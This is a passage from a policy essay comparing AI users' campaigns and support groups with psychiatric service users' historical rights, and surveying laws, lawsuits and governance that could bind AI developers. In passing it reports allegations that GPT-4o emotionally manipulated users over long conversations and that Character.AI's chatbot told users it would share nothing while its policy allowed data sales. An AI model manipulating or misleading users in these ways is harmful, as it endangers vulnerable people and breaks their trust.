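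Michigan Public (2026) put the support group's membership at around 200 in January 2026, including relatives and friends as well as people who had spiralled themselves. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* puts it at about 400, with about 20 at each weekly meeting. That attendance is slightly higher than most English patients' groups drew to a full meeting. Defenders of AI harassed the group in its early days, so it now vets newcomers.

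Allan Brooks, a moderator who went through a spiral himself, told Futurism that the group exists to support people coping with the aftermath and to "help break people out" of spirals they are still in. The wider project also collects accounts of harm and presses for stronger safeguards. It funds itself and has hired Brooks as its first employee. The AI Recovery Collective, another peer-support group, depends even more on one person, its founder, who has paid for everything so far and is asking for donations to make it a permanent organisation. The founder calls the people it helps "survivors", as the more radical psychiatric patients called themselves.

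These groups reach only a small part of the people they might speak for. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users, then about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms, and many would presumably have been ill anyway. But if ChatGPT had harmed even one in a hundred of them, that would be 5,600 people in a single week, many times the Human Line Project's membership.

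Bereaved parents are far fewer, but legislators have listened to them. In September 2025 Matthew Raine, Adam's father, and Megan Garcia testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Garcia's fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. In their lawsuit the Raines asked for age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide. They had also set up a foundation in their son's name. According to 量子位, seven more lawsuits followed in November, alleging that GPT-4o had manipulated users emotionally over long conversations.

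OpenAI introduced parental controls in the month of the hearing, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. Families had sued both companies, so it is impossible to say how much the parents' testimony achieved by itself. Some other changes, such as moving sensitive conversations to another model, are ones the Human Line Project's members would welcome. They are also hard to credit to a group of a few hundred people, because OpenAI was facing lawsuits and bad publicity at the time.

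### Opposite demands about the same decisions

These groups make many conflicting demands about the same model, GPT-4o. Its supporters want OpenAI to bring it back or let others run it, while families blame it for deaths and breakdowns. If OpenAI published the weights, anyone with suitable computers could run the model without the safeguards that the families want, and OpenAI could not withdraw it again.

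The groups also disagree about OpenAI's switching of models during sensitive conversations. Parents who want a chatbot to end a conversation about suicide methods would probably regard a switch to a more cautious model as the minimum a company should do. The #keep4o movement says 79 per cent of the people in its survey who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid found it harder or impossible to use because of the switching. Some avoided ChatGPT during crises because they expected it to intervene in ways they found disempowering. The campaigners therefore want a "Safety Waiver", which would presumably let users opt out of the switching.

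The American split between consumers and survivors only partly fits this dispute. GPT-4o's supporters resemble the consumers in valuing the service and wanting a better version of it, but they also want to refuse protection they never asked for, which brings them closer to the survivors, who fought forced treatment. Members of the Human Line Project share the survivors' sense that something they trusted harmed them. But the people who had suffered most from psychiatry usually wanted it to have less power over them, while many people harmed by chatbots, including these members, want developers to use more of their power over what chatbots do.

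The groups also disagree about who is ill. The #keep4o movement rejects the term "AI psychosis" and accuses the industry of calling its customers unstable in order to silence them. The Human Line Project's volunteers talk to people who are spiralling using a method that others use with people in psychosis. #keep4o members might regard somebody who believes that GPT-4o is a friend with a soul as a fellow campaigner, while Human Line Project volunteers might think the same person needs rescuing.

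Relatives are a further complication, as they were in psychiatry. Parents of people with severe mental illness founded what is now the National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI) in 1979, and it supported some forms of compulsory treatment that survivors opposed. NAMI is now developing a guide to AI tools and says it will involve both family members and people who have been ill themselves. The Human Line Project, founded by a relative, brings former users and relatives together in one group. It may avoid the takeovers by outsiders that Chamberlin saw in mixed patients' groups, especially as its first employee is a former user, but relatives and users will not always want the same thing. For example, a mother may want an alert when her teenage son mentions suicide, while he may want somewhere private to talk about it.

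Bereaved parents have a strong claim to be heard, but they cannot represent users as a former patient could represent patients. Their children can no longer say what they would have wanted, and the parents may never have used the product. They speak from their own loss and on behalf of other families. If a developer set aside one seat for "users" and gave it to either a bereaved parent or a supporter of GPT-4o, the other group would have good reason to say that nobody was representing them.

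### Ordinary customers or people with a cause

On one view, AI users are ordinary customers, with no more common identity than people who own the same make of washing machine. If this is right, their complaints should mostly be about quality, price and choice. Protests should follow changes that make a product worse, and die down once the company gives way or most users get used to the change or find a substitute.

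On the alternative view, hardly anyone identifies as an "AI user", but people can come to identify with others who have suffered the same harm, depended on the same model or lost access to it. If so, we would expect some groups to outlast the events that produced them, and their members to care how other people describe them. We would also expect several separate groups, which may not agree with one another.

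Some of the evidence fits the first view. The Replika protest seems to have lost its force after Luka restored the feature for most of the users who had lost it. Wu shows that posts about GPT-4o rose and fell with OpenAI's announcements. *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), a petition against OpenAI's plan to retire an older voice mode on 11 December 2026, describes its supporters as "customers" and asks only for the old voices to remain alongside the new ones. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that users called the news "painful" and said that the replacement was worse. People say much the same when a company discontinues any product they like.

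But ordinary customers would have had little reason to keep campaigning for GPT-4o eight months after its retirement, when better models were available and OpenAI was not answering. 量子位 quotes a supporter who wrote that they were still there every day, and that this was neither delusion nor illness. Only about 2 per cent of the posts Wu analysed were mainly about finding an alternative, and the objections to stigma are hard to explain as complaints about a product. These figures describe the campaigners and not GPT-4o's users in general, because people who quietly switched to another model had no reason to post under the campaign's hashtag.

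The support groups are stronger evidence for the second view. Their members meet every week, help one another and vet newcomers. A product change that would satisfy an ordinary customer could not undo what happened to them. The groups also offer, in Olson's terms, a benefit that only participants receive. They are the closest equivalent in the AI case to the early patients' groups.

Some GPT-4o supporters rely on an identity they already had. The petition *Open Source GPT-4o* argues that the model served as assistive technology for neurodivergent people, such as those with autism, and that American disability law should therefore protect it. The petition had 1,234 signatures the day after GPT-4o was retired (Damore, 2026, *Open Source GPT-4o Petition*). Its legal argument may not succeed, but disabled people already have organisations, a history of campaigning and experience of official consultation.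 They could form a constituency on AI without first thinking of themselves as AI users.

The customer view is therefore right about all but a small minority of the billion users. This weakens the precedent less than it seems to, because most people who received psychiatric treatment never thought of themselves as part of a movement either. But AI users lack a grievance as powerful as forced treatment. Lai found that 28 per cent of posts describing a loss of choice made rights-based claims, against 15 per cent of other posts, so compulsion may unite AI users too. However, unlike a patient on a locked ward, who could not leave, a subscriber whom OpenAI has "forced" to use GPT-5 can cancel.

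AI campaigns may also find it harder to replace their members. Hospitals kept admitting new patients, who were treated the same way and had the same reasons to join. Support groups for people harmed by chatbots will have new members as long as chatbots harm people, but almost nobody can now become attached to GPT-4o for the first time. The campaign to save it will probably shrink unless it takes up a cause that users of other models share. On 7 October 2026, one long-standing supporter proposed that OpenAI adopt an archive policy for all the models it retires. People who miss GPT-5.6 would have reason to support the same policy, though there is little sign so far that the two groups have worked together.

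## The legal seats and powers psychiatric users won

Most English patients' groups were tiny, but they had a good deal of contact with officials. In the 2001 survey that NSUN publishes, 72 per cent of groups said they consulted with decision makers, and 66 per cent had representatives on planning bodies or committees. Neither figure measures how much power they had. In one English hospital, a patients' council collapsed because managers did not support it. In the Netherlands, a client council can veto a hospital's general policy on safety, and if the board ignores the veto, its decision may be legally void.

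The arrangements users won differed in who held seats, what information members could see and how they could use it. They differed most in what happened to an institution that ignored them.

### Consultation in England

The *National Health Service and Community Care Act* (1990) required little of local authorities, despite its reputation as the law that brought English service users into planning. Under section 46, each authority had to publish a plan for its community care services and keep it under review. In doing so, the authority had to consult health authorities, housing bodies and those voluntary organisations that "appear to the authority to represent the interests" of service users or private carers.

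This wording let each authority decide whose criticism to hear. An authority that consulted a large charity for relatives but overlooked a small group of former patients had probably complied. Section 46 did not give the organisations a seat, money, access to the authority's papers or a right to a reply, and an authority could comply by listening to them without changing anything.

In England, even this duty lasted only until 2003, when a junior health minister signed the Department of Health's *Community Care Plans (Disapplication) (England) Order 2003*, which ended the duty to plan and, with it, the duty to consult. The order is a few lines long and did not require a new Act of Parliament. Local authorities could not release themselves from section 46, but central government could release them at any time.

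Patients' councils in English hospitals had even less legal backing. *A Final Brick in the Wall?* (Barnes, 2007) traces the one in Nottingham to Dutch visitors who described their country's patients' councils at a conference in Brighton in 1985. The county's social services department then paid for a Dutch activist, Wouter van der Graaf, to spend three months in the city. In January 1986 members of a new support group visited the wards of Saxondale Hospital to suggest a council, and the patients held a meeting on the spot. One complaint was that an evening club had lasted only twenty minutes because the person running it arrived late. The support group took this to the hospital's managers and got an immediate result.

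Three months later the hospital banned the group. The managers had not told a consultant psychiatrist about the visits, and he objected to outsiders meeting "his" patients. At Mapperley, another Nottingham hospital, patients held their first council meeting in September 1986. That council folded the following year because it lacked management support, but it started again in 1988 and ran successfully until the hospital closed.

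The people at these meetings were current patients, which was true of few later official bodies. But they saw only what managers chose to show them, and if managers did nothing about a complaint, patients could only repeat it. From 1992 a city-wide council brought users of different services together with managers. The managers then invited the Nottingham Advocacy Group, which had grown out of the original support group, to send representatives to committees, but not to join the board of the trust that ran the services.

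By 1995 the group was receiving money from the health authority, social services, the trust, a charity and a local brewery, although Barnes calls much of this funding short-term and fragile. The easiest work to fund was citizen advocacy, in which an advocate supports one person over a long period. People saw it as the "least troublesome" thing the group did. In 1995–96 the health authority agreed to pay for advocacy under a written specification, renewable each year. This contract to provide a service did not give patients a right to a council.

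### Review by American planning councils

The American planning councils have a firmer basis. They date from Public Law 99-660 of 1986, and Congress enacted their present rules in 1992. The U.S. Code's title on *The Public Health and Welfare* makes a council a condition of the federal block grant for community mental health services. *State Behavioral Health Planning Councils* (2023), a manual from SAMHSA, the federal agency that pays the grant, puts the number of recipients at 59, including Washington, DC, and several territories and Pacific island states.

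A council must review the state's plan for the grant and recommend changes, advocate for people with mental illness, and assess at least once a year whether the state's mental health services are adequate. The state must show the council the plan and the state's report on the previous year. It may reject any of the council's recommendations, but it must send them to the federal government with the plan.

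A state therefore cannot hide the council's objections from the agency that funds it, but it would probably still get its full grant if it rejected every recommendation. A formula based on factors such as population determines the size of the grant, and SAMHSA explains that states need only meet the minimum legal requirements to receive it.

The law also requires each council to include officials responsible for mental health, education, vocational rehabilitation, criminal justice, housing, social services and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Councils must also include adults who use or have used services for serious mental illness, and relatives. State employees and providers of mental health services together may fill no more than half of the seats.

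On a council of 40, at most 20 members may be state employees or providers. The other 20 must come from outside those two groups, but they may be parents, spouses or other interested citizens rather than service users. The law requires councils to include users but does not say how many, so a council could satisfy the 50 per cent rule by filling those 20 seats with two users, twelve relatives and six other citizens. Users would then have 5 per cent of the votes. The U.S. Code requires enough parents of children with a serious emotional disturbance to represent such children adequately, but it has no equivalent rule for adults who use services.

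SAMHSA recommends that people with "lived experience" make up at least half of each council. But it counts parents of children who receive services toward that half, so a council of 40 could meet the recommendation with 18 parents and two users.

In some states the governor appoints every member, and in others the appointments are made by the director of the agency whose plan the council reviews. The law requires them to include service users but does little to protect any particular one, so an official who dislikes a user's opinions may be able to choose a different user next time.

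### Jobs inside the administration

Public mental health systems also hired people who had used their services, typically to run an office of consumer affairs. An employee can see much more of a department's work than a council that reviews its plan once a year, and can object to a policy before managers have settled it. That may make a job more valuable than a council seat, but it is also less secure, because the employee works for the department whose decisions they may question.

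*Strengthening the Consumer Voice in Managed Care* (Sabin and Daniels, 2002) reports six criteria for a successful office. They come from a national association of consumers and survivors who work as mental health administrators, which can recommend them but cannot enforce them. Consumers should help plan the office and hire its staff, and its director should openly identify as a consumer. The director should belong to the senior management team, have adequate support and work for change. Other senior managers should not use the director's presence as a reason to talk to consumers less.

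One person who had done such a job told Sabin and Daniels that a lone consumer post was "probably a waste of time and a setup for failure" if top managers were not involved. Another said that an employee could be "the vessel of the consumers but not the voice", and had to keep pressing for other consumers to be heard.

The federal Center for Mental Health Services hired Paolo del Vecchio as its first consumer affairs specialist. He came to think a permanent formal body was needed, and persuaded the centre to add a subcommittee of consumers to its National Advisory Council. According to PsychiatryOnline, representatives of consumer organisations designed the selection process, and more than 100 people applied for the nine places. The subcommittee's tasks included watching for new legislation on involuntary treatment. Its members listed more than 25 matters that needed attention.

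The parent council unanimously accepted the subcommittee's first three recommendations. Two concerned wording, such as using "discrimination and stigma" instead of "stigma" alone, and the third called for research on the value of the consumer and survivor movement. These recommendations may have been worthwhile, but they required very little of the council, and it had no obligation to be as agreeable about forced treatment.

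### Investigation and litigation

The US Congress's *Protection and Advocacy for Mentally Ill Individuals Act* (1986) funded an organisation in each state that could investigate hospitals and take them to court, but it gave patients no part in running them. Congress had found that people with mental illness were vulnerable to abuse and serious injury, and that the states' own monitoring was frequently inadequate.

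Congress gave the work to the systems that already protected people with developmental disabilities. As enacted, the law required each system to be independent of every agency in the state that provided treatment, and gave it access to the facilities where patients lived. Each system could investigate abuse or neglect if someone reported it or if there was probable cause to believe it had happened. The law defined abuse to include rape, beatings and unlawful restraint, and neglect to include failing to provide adequate food, a safe environment or a proper treatment plan.

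Patients' records were confidential, but a patient or legal guardian could authorise the advocates to read them. If a patient was too ill to give permission and had no guardian, or had only the state as guardian, the advocates could read the records without permission as long as they had received a complaint or had probable cause to suspect abuse or neglect. Without this rule, a hospital could have withheld the records of the patients who were least able to complain.

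A hospital that ignored the advocates risked a lawsuit, because the advocates could pursue administrative and legal remedies for patients, and for former patients over anything that happened within 90 days of discharge. They normally had to try administrative channels first, but could go to court if those were too slow, or immediately if a patient faced imminent serious harm.

These powers were strong but narrow. The Act protected people who lived in a facility or had just left one, but did not cover those who had only ever attended an outpatient clinic. The powers also dealt mainly with past wrongs. Advocates could sue a hospital over an illegal restraint, but they had no vote on its budget or on how many nurses it employed.

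Service users' own role was advisory. Each system had to set up a board to advise it on policies and priorities, and at least half the members had to be current or former users or their relatives. As on the planning councils, relatives could take nearly all of those places. The other members included lawyers, mental health professionals and a service provider.

Congress authorised $10 million for the systems in 1986, $10.5 million in 1987 and just over $11 million in 1988. Each state was to receive at least $125,000 if Congress appropriated the money. The three-year total of about $31.5 million was more than six times the nearly $5 million in federal grants to projects run by former patients between 1987 and 1992. The comparison is rough because an authorisation only sets a ceiling on funding, but Congress was evidently more willing to fund professionals acting for patients than patients'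 own advocacy.

The Act also restated a bill of rights for mental health patients, including the right to take part in planning their own treatment. It included these rights only as part of "the sense of the Congress" that states should review their laws, so no state had to act. Advocates had public money and the power to sue, but they depended on existing state law for many of the listed rights.

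### Advice and consent in the Netherlands

Dutch law has gone furthest toward giving service users power over decisions before an institution makes them. Since 1996 it has required care institutions to set up client councils. A law that took effect on 1 July 2020 strengthened the councils' powers. That law covers general hospitals, nursing homes and disability care as well as psychiatry.

The *Wet medezeggenschap cliënten zorginstellingen 2018* (2018), published in the government's legal database, Wettenbank, requires a council wherever more than ten people normally provide care, or more than 25 in certain outpatient services. Each institution must have written rules on how members get their seats that make the council reasonably representative, and it needs the council's consent to adopt them.

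| Power | What it covers | If the institution disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Mergers, closing or greatly expanding a service, major reorganisation, the budget and accounts | It must normally discuss the matter with the council and give written reasons, but it may go ahead |
| Consent | General policy on quality, safety and hygiene, on admission and on ending care; the complaints procedure; the procedure for drawing up care plans | It may go ahead only with permission from a disputes committee |
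| Unsolicited advice | Anything that matters to clients | It must give reasons, and on subjects that need consent the committee can order it to follow the advice |
| Binding nomination | At least one member of the supervisory board | It has to accept the nominee unless he or she clearly fails to meet the agreed profile or legal requirements |

Suppose a psychiatric clinic wants a new general policy on searching patients' rooms for dangerous objects. It must send the council the proposal in writing, early enough for members to form a proper opinion. If they are inclined to refuse, they must normally meet the clinic at least once before giving their reasons in writing. The clinic can then drop the policy, change it or ask the disputes committee for permission to proceed. The committee may grant permission only if the council's refusal is unreasonable or the clinic has weighty reasons for the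 policy. If the clinic goes ahead without consent or permission, the council has a month to declare the decision void.

The clinic and the council each appoint one member of the committee, and those two choose a third. The clinic can instead use a committee that organisations of clients and providers have set up jointly. The committee first tries to mediate, and if that fails it issues a binding ruling. Either side then has three months to appeal to the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes within organisations. The court cannot order the council to pay the clinic's costs.

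The 1996 law was weaker on the same subjects. VGN (2018), the association of Dutch disability care providers, explains that a provider could override a council's "reinforced" advice if the committee found this reasonable after weighing the interests involved. Hofman, Kubben and colleagues (2025) note in *Wet en werking*, an evaluation for the Dutch health ministry, that the committee now asks whether the council's refusal was reasonable. The change matters most when both sides have a reasonable case. The provider would have won under the old test, but the council should now win unless the provider has weighty reasons.

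The law also requires an institution to give its council whatever information it reasonably needs, in a form that members can understand. The institution must pay the council's necessary costs, including training and independent support. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, it does not have to pay for the council's lawyer in proceedings before the disputes committee, though a group of volunteers might want one there.

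An institution may dissolve a council only if the council persistently fails to represent clients' common interests, and only with the consent of either the council itself or the disputes committee. Such rules could have made a big difference to the Mapperley council, which had to rely on its managers' goodwill. The Dutch councils that inspired it were operating at least eleven years before the 1996 law gave them a right to exist, so for a time the two countries had much the same kind of body.

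Hofman and colleagues looked at 4,305 Dutch providers that had published reports for 2023 and found that 59 per cent still had no council. Most of these said the law did not require one, often because they were too small. But 13 per cent of those without a council, about 330 providers, acknowledged that they were breaking the law. Some were still starting up, and others said that no clients wanted to join. The health inspectorate can take action against an institution that has no council, but it does not supervise most of a council's other rights.

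Where councils exist, people disagree about how much they achieve. Hofman and colleagues surveyed council members, their support staff and managers. About 38 per cent of respondents said the council's formal advice had never or rarely changed a decision, while 51 per cent said it had done so regularly, often or always. Trade associations and umbrella bodies distributed the questionnaire, so the respondents were not a random sample.

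Some of them also misunderstood the law. Nearly fifty of the 538 people who answered the question, or about 9 per cent, said their council had asked the Enterprise Chamber for an inquiry into mismanagement, but the court had received three such requests. In the same survey, 81 per cent said their council had used its right of consent in the previous four years, and that figure may also be too high.

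Councils and institutions had appealed against committee rulings only eight times since the new law took effect. This could mean that the two sides usually settle their differences, or that clients do not want to fight the people who look after them. Some respondents had not sought a court inquiry because they had resolved conflicts through talks or mediation, and others because they feared that a formal procedure would damage the relationship.

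In July 2026 the Dutch government (2026) told parliament that the evaluation showed the law was adequate, but it was less positive about councils' actual influence. Two months earlier, five organisations that represent clients or support their councils had asked for earmarked funds for training and support, according to a separate letter from the Dutch government (2026). Councils have a right to reasonable funding, but the law sets no amount, so each council has to agree one with the institution it is supposed to challenge.

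The law leaves out some of the people over whom psychiatry has the most power. The duty to have a council does not apply to prisons, young offenders' institutions or the secure clinics that treat offenders under a court order. In ordinary psychiatric care, however, councils have additional rights at institutions that come under the compulsory mental health care act, according to the government's summary of the law, Officiële bekendmakingen's *De Wmcz 2018 in het kort*.

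### Which arrangements gave standing

Psychiatric users gained standing, which the decision-maker cannot withdraw at will, from three of these arrangements and only voice from the others.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | Who pays for the users' side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation under the 1990 Act | Statute, until 2003 in England | Nobody, under section 46 | Voice |
| Nottingham patients' councils | None | Public bodies, charities and firms, often short-term | Voice |
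| Offices of consumer affairs | The employer's decision | The employer | Voice |
| State planning councils | Condition of a federal grant | The state, which must maintain the council | Standing to review |
| Protection and advocacy systems | Federal statute | Federal government | Standing to challenge, through advocates |
| Dutch client councils | Statute | The institution, by law | Standing to take part and to challenge |

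The 1990 Act is the hardest to classify. It legally required local authorities to consult organisations they regarded as representing users, but each authority decided which organisations those were, and no organisation could claim a place in the consultation. Planning councils only just qualify as giving users standing. A state must let users review its plan and must pass on the council's objections, but users cannot make the state change anything.

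The strongest powers required both a statute and money. Section 46 created a legal duty but provided no money for the organisations it was meant to involve, and central government later removed the duty. In Nottingham, public bodies paid for good work year after year without giving patients any right to it. American advocates had a statute and federal funds. Dutch councils have a statute and a legal claim on their institution's budget, which is funded mostly by compulsory insurance and public money.

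Statute matters partly by definition, since rights that an institution cannot take back usually come from law. Money matters in practice, because advocates who could not pay lawyers would have gained little from the right to sue, and a Dutch council that had to raise its own funds would struggle to judge a hospital's safety policy in time to veto it.

Only the Dutch law gives such a veto to the service users' own council. The American advocates could take a hospital to court, but the users on their boards could only advise them. The Dutch veto is the closest parallel to what AI users might want from a developer, because it covers general policy on safety. However, an institution can get permission to override it if its reasons are strong enough.

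## What could oblige an AI developer to listen

American lawmakers got service users onto planning councils by making it a condition of funding the states wanted. AI developers get most of their money from customers and investors, so legislators have little funding to attach such a condition to. In the summer of 2025, the US Defense Department awarded OpenAI and three other developers contracts worth up to $200 million each, but ChatGPT's 100 million paying users would bring in $9.6 billion a year even if each spent only $8 a month. OpenAI could therefore afford to turn down a contract that required it to seat users on a committee.

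The US government has used conditional funding to discourage AI regulation. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes three tactics against state AI laws, including an executive order that threatens to withhold federal funds. Any obligation on developers to listen will therefore have to come from something other than federal funding conditions.

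### What the safety statutes give users

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. None of the three laws gives users rights as a group.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a way for people to contact it, but it does not have to answer them. Anyone may also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers but does not have to review those from the public.

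Employees who manage the risk of such incidents have much stronger rights. At a large company, they can report a danger anonymously through an internal process, and the company must update them every month on its response. They can also sue if the company retaliates. California's law therefore includes a duty to reply to staff, but not to users.

The law also leaves out most of what users complain about. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Adam Raine's death would almost certainly not have counted as a critical safety incident either, because that category covers events such as the theft of model weights and loss of control over a model. SB 53 gives seats to people who might speak for users on only one body, a consortium to plan a public computing cluster. Three of its fourteen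 seats go to stakeholders such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The consortium needs separate funding before it can start, and it dissolves after delivering its report.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect, has the same contact requirement and bars private lawsuits under the act. It also forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of oversight costs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version before final passage, has a similar registration rule and adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor can read documents that the public sees only in redacted form, but is hired and paid by the developer. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its legal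 duties, not whether users would have chosen different duties.

Of the requirements in these laws, registration is the most like the condition on a mental health grant. A state that can make a company file a statement before it operates could also make it show that it has consulted a user council. The present fine would be far too small to enforce such a requirement. A company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day on top of unpaid fees. Over a year the fine comes to $365,000, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

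The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further, though it gives users no seat either. Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the act can complain to a national authority. Under the EU's Representative Actions Directive, approved consumer organisations can also enforce the act in court on behalf of consumers as a group. This gives consumers standing to bring challenges through an organisation, somewhat like the standing that American patients gained from the 1986 advocacy law. Courts have yet to settle how far this standing applies to the makers of general-purpose models, whom the European Commission supervises. It also depends on a breach, and a developer that withdraws a popular model on two weeks' notice has probably broken no rule.

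Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, objects that SB 53 and the AI Act both rely mainly on self-assessment. The company runs the tests, chooses the method and defines the harmful behaviour it is testing for. Users might well dispute that definition. Supporters of GPT-4o and bereaved parents would disagree about what counts as a harmful response to a distressed person, and these laws give neither group a right to see a draft of the company's definition.

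| Law | Status in December 2026 | What users can do | Who can go to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Contact the developer; report an incident to the state | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | The same | Attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | The same | Attorney general |
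| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Complain to a national authority | Authorities; approved consumer organisations |

Congress could override the American laws. The frontier-model rules in a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, closely follow those in the three state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the bill the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override state AI laws. A state that had made user councils a condition of registration could lose that power without voting on it, much as English local authorities' duty to consult disappeared in 2003.

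### Chatbot laws and the right to sue

A second group of laws is closer to users' experience. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a survey by the Virginia legislature's technology commission (JCOTS), counts around 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, of which 16 had become law by the end of July. Most require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and operators to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. Several states focused on minors because the White House's order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety.

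These laws mostly leave enforcement to the state attorney general, whose office JCOTS describes as often short of resources. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is an exception because it lets people injured by a violation sue for an injunction and for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. But many of the advocacy groups that had endorsed the bill withdrew their support after legislators changed it at the industry's request, for instance by exempting smart speakers and video games.

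One of two bills introduced in Virginia in 2026 would also have let harmed users, or the parents of harmed minors, sue for damages and injunctions. The legislature sent both bills to JCOTS for study, and neither has become law. JCOTS recommends trying again, but its list of options gives enforcement to the attorney general. It also advises legislators to consult young people and youth organisations on the next draft. That would give young people a voice in making the law, but not in a company's later decisions.

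The boldest proposal is a model bill for states, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026). It would make a provider liable for any injury its chatbot caused a user, even if the provider had taken all reasonable care. Users could also sue over breaches of the bill's privacy, security and disclosure rules. Providers would have to assess their chatbots every month for risks to users, using measures set by the attorney general. Ignoring users could therefore cost a provider money if they were injured, but the provider could comply with the whole bill without consulting any of them.

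Congress has passed none of the federal chatbot bills. The KIDS Act had got furthest by August 2026, when it had passed the House of Representatives. It would require chatbots to offer minors crisis resources and reminders to take a break. The GUARD Act would ban minors from using AI companions. At the end of November, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) noted that there was still no federal law specifically requiring chatbot companies to test for harm to children.

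A private right to sue lets an injured user decide whether to bring a case. If only the attorney general can act, the user has to persuade an official that the case deserves attention. But even with a private right, the user has to wait for an injury, or at least a violation, before suing.

### What the lawsuits and the federal inquiry changed

Some families sued without waiting for these statutes. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case proceed. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, a ruling that might have ended the case. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and by November the company faced five wrongful-death suits.

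In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for safety and how they limited harm to children. The FTC can demand this information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Aaronson and Moreno report that OpenAI then created a committee of eight experts to advise it on users' mental well-being. JCOTS's August 2026 survey lists no penalty or order arising from the inquiry, but it does list new lawsuits by states, including Kentucky's against Character.AI in January 2026 and Florida's against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June.

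This pressure probably helped to produce the parental controls and age limits of late 2025, but it gave families no right to hear about the next change or object to it. Similarly, a psychiatric hospital that settles with an injured patient can then rewrite its restraint policy without showing the new version to anyone on the ward.

Lawsuits also push developers toward restriction. A court is much more likely to award damages to parents whose child has died than to an adult whose chatbot switched to a more cautious model mid-conversation, or who lost a model that helped them work. Suppose a restriction costs the company $1 million and lowers its expected damages by $3 million. The company will adopt it. If the same restriction deprives users of something they would value at $10 million, that loss matters to the company's finances only as far as it leads people to cancel. Some restrictions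 justify such a loss, especially where lives are at stake, but liability gives the company no reason to find out how large the loss is.

Regulators can sometimes make a private company create a new oversight body as well as pay a penalty. When the US Federal Trade Commission settled with Facebook in 2019, the company paid $5 billion and had to set up an independent privacy committee on its board, whose members its chief executive could not remove alone. The settlement did not require any user to sit on the committee, but a settlement with a chatbot developer could include a user council on the same principle.

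Character.AI's users will probably never get a formal say in its safety decisions. On 12 October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy and put itself up for sale. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributes the filing to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The company's assets include its users' conversations. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company's chatbot had told people who asked that it would share nothing without their permission, while the privacy policy seemed to allow some sales. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), by early December an anonymous bidder was offering $10 million for the platform and nearly all its private data, including chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, which works out to less than 50 cents an account.

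In this case the users do have somebody to speak for them. After attorneys general raised concerns, the court ordered an independent consumer privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data. Under American bankruptcy law, such an ombudsman can appear at the sale hearing even if the company objects, and the court can restrict or block the sale. This gives users a say before the decision is made, which the damages suits did not. But the users did not choose the ombudsman, a privacy expert who advises only on privacy and not on whether the 12 million monthly users want the service to survive or change.

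### Who can bind the company

An obligation could also come from the people who control a developer. Anthropic's filing to go public, dated 26 October 2026, identifies them, according to a Fortune article that month on the company's share structure. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost all other matters, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a separate company carries 50.1 per cent of the vote. The founders lose this control once that separate company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

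Users could therefore not outvote the founders even if they bought every share on the market. The trust is more promising because it could choose a director with a background in a users' group without any other shareholder's consent. But unless the company reserved the seat for such a director in its governing documents and made that rule hard to change, later trustees could give it to someone else, so users would have an ally on the board but no standing.

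When OpenAI wanted to restructure its business in 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to stop it. They let the plan proceed that October in return for promises about control of the company. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and the foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. This is a closer counterpart to the mental health grant than any government contract, because the company needed something only the state could give. The attorneys general asked for safety oversight and continued charitable control. They could also have asked for a user council, and somebody may do so the next time a developer needs such permission.

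Both companies are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, including users. But users cannot sue if the directors ignore their interests. Only shareholders can, and only if together they own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

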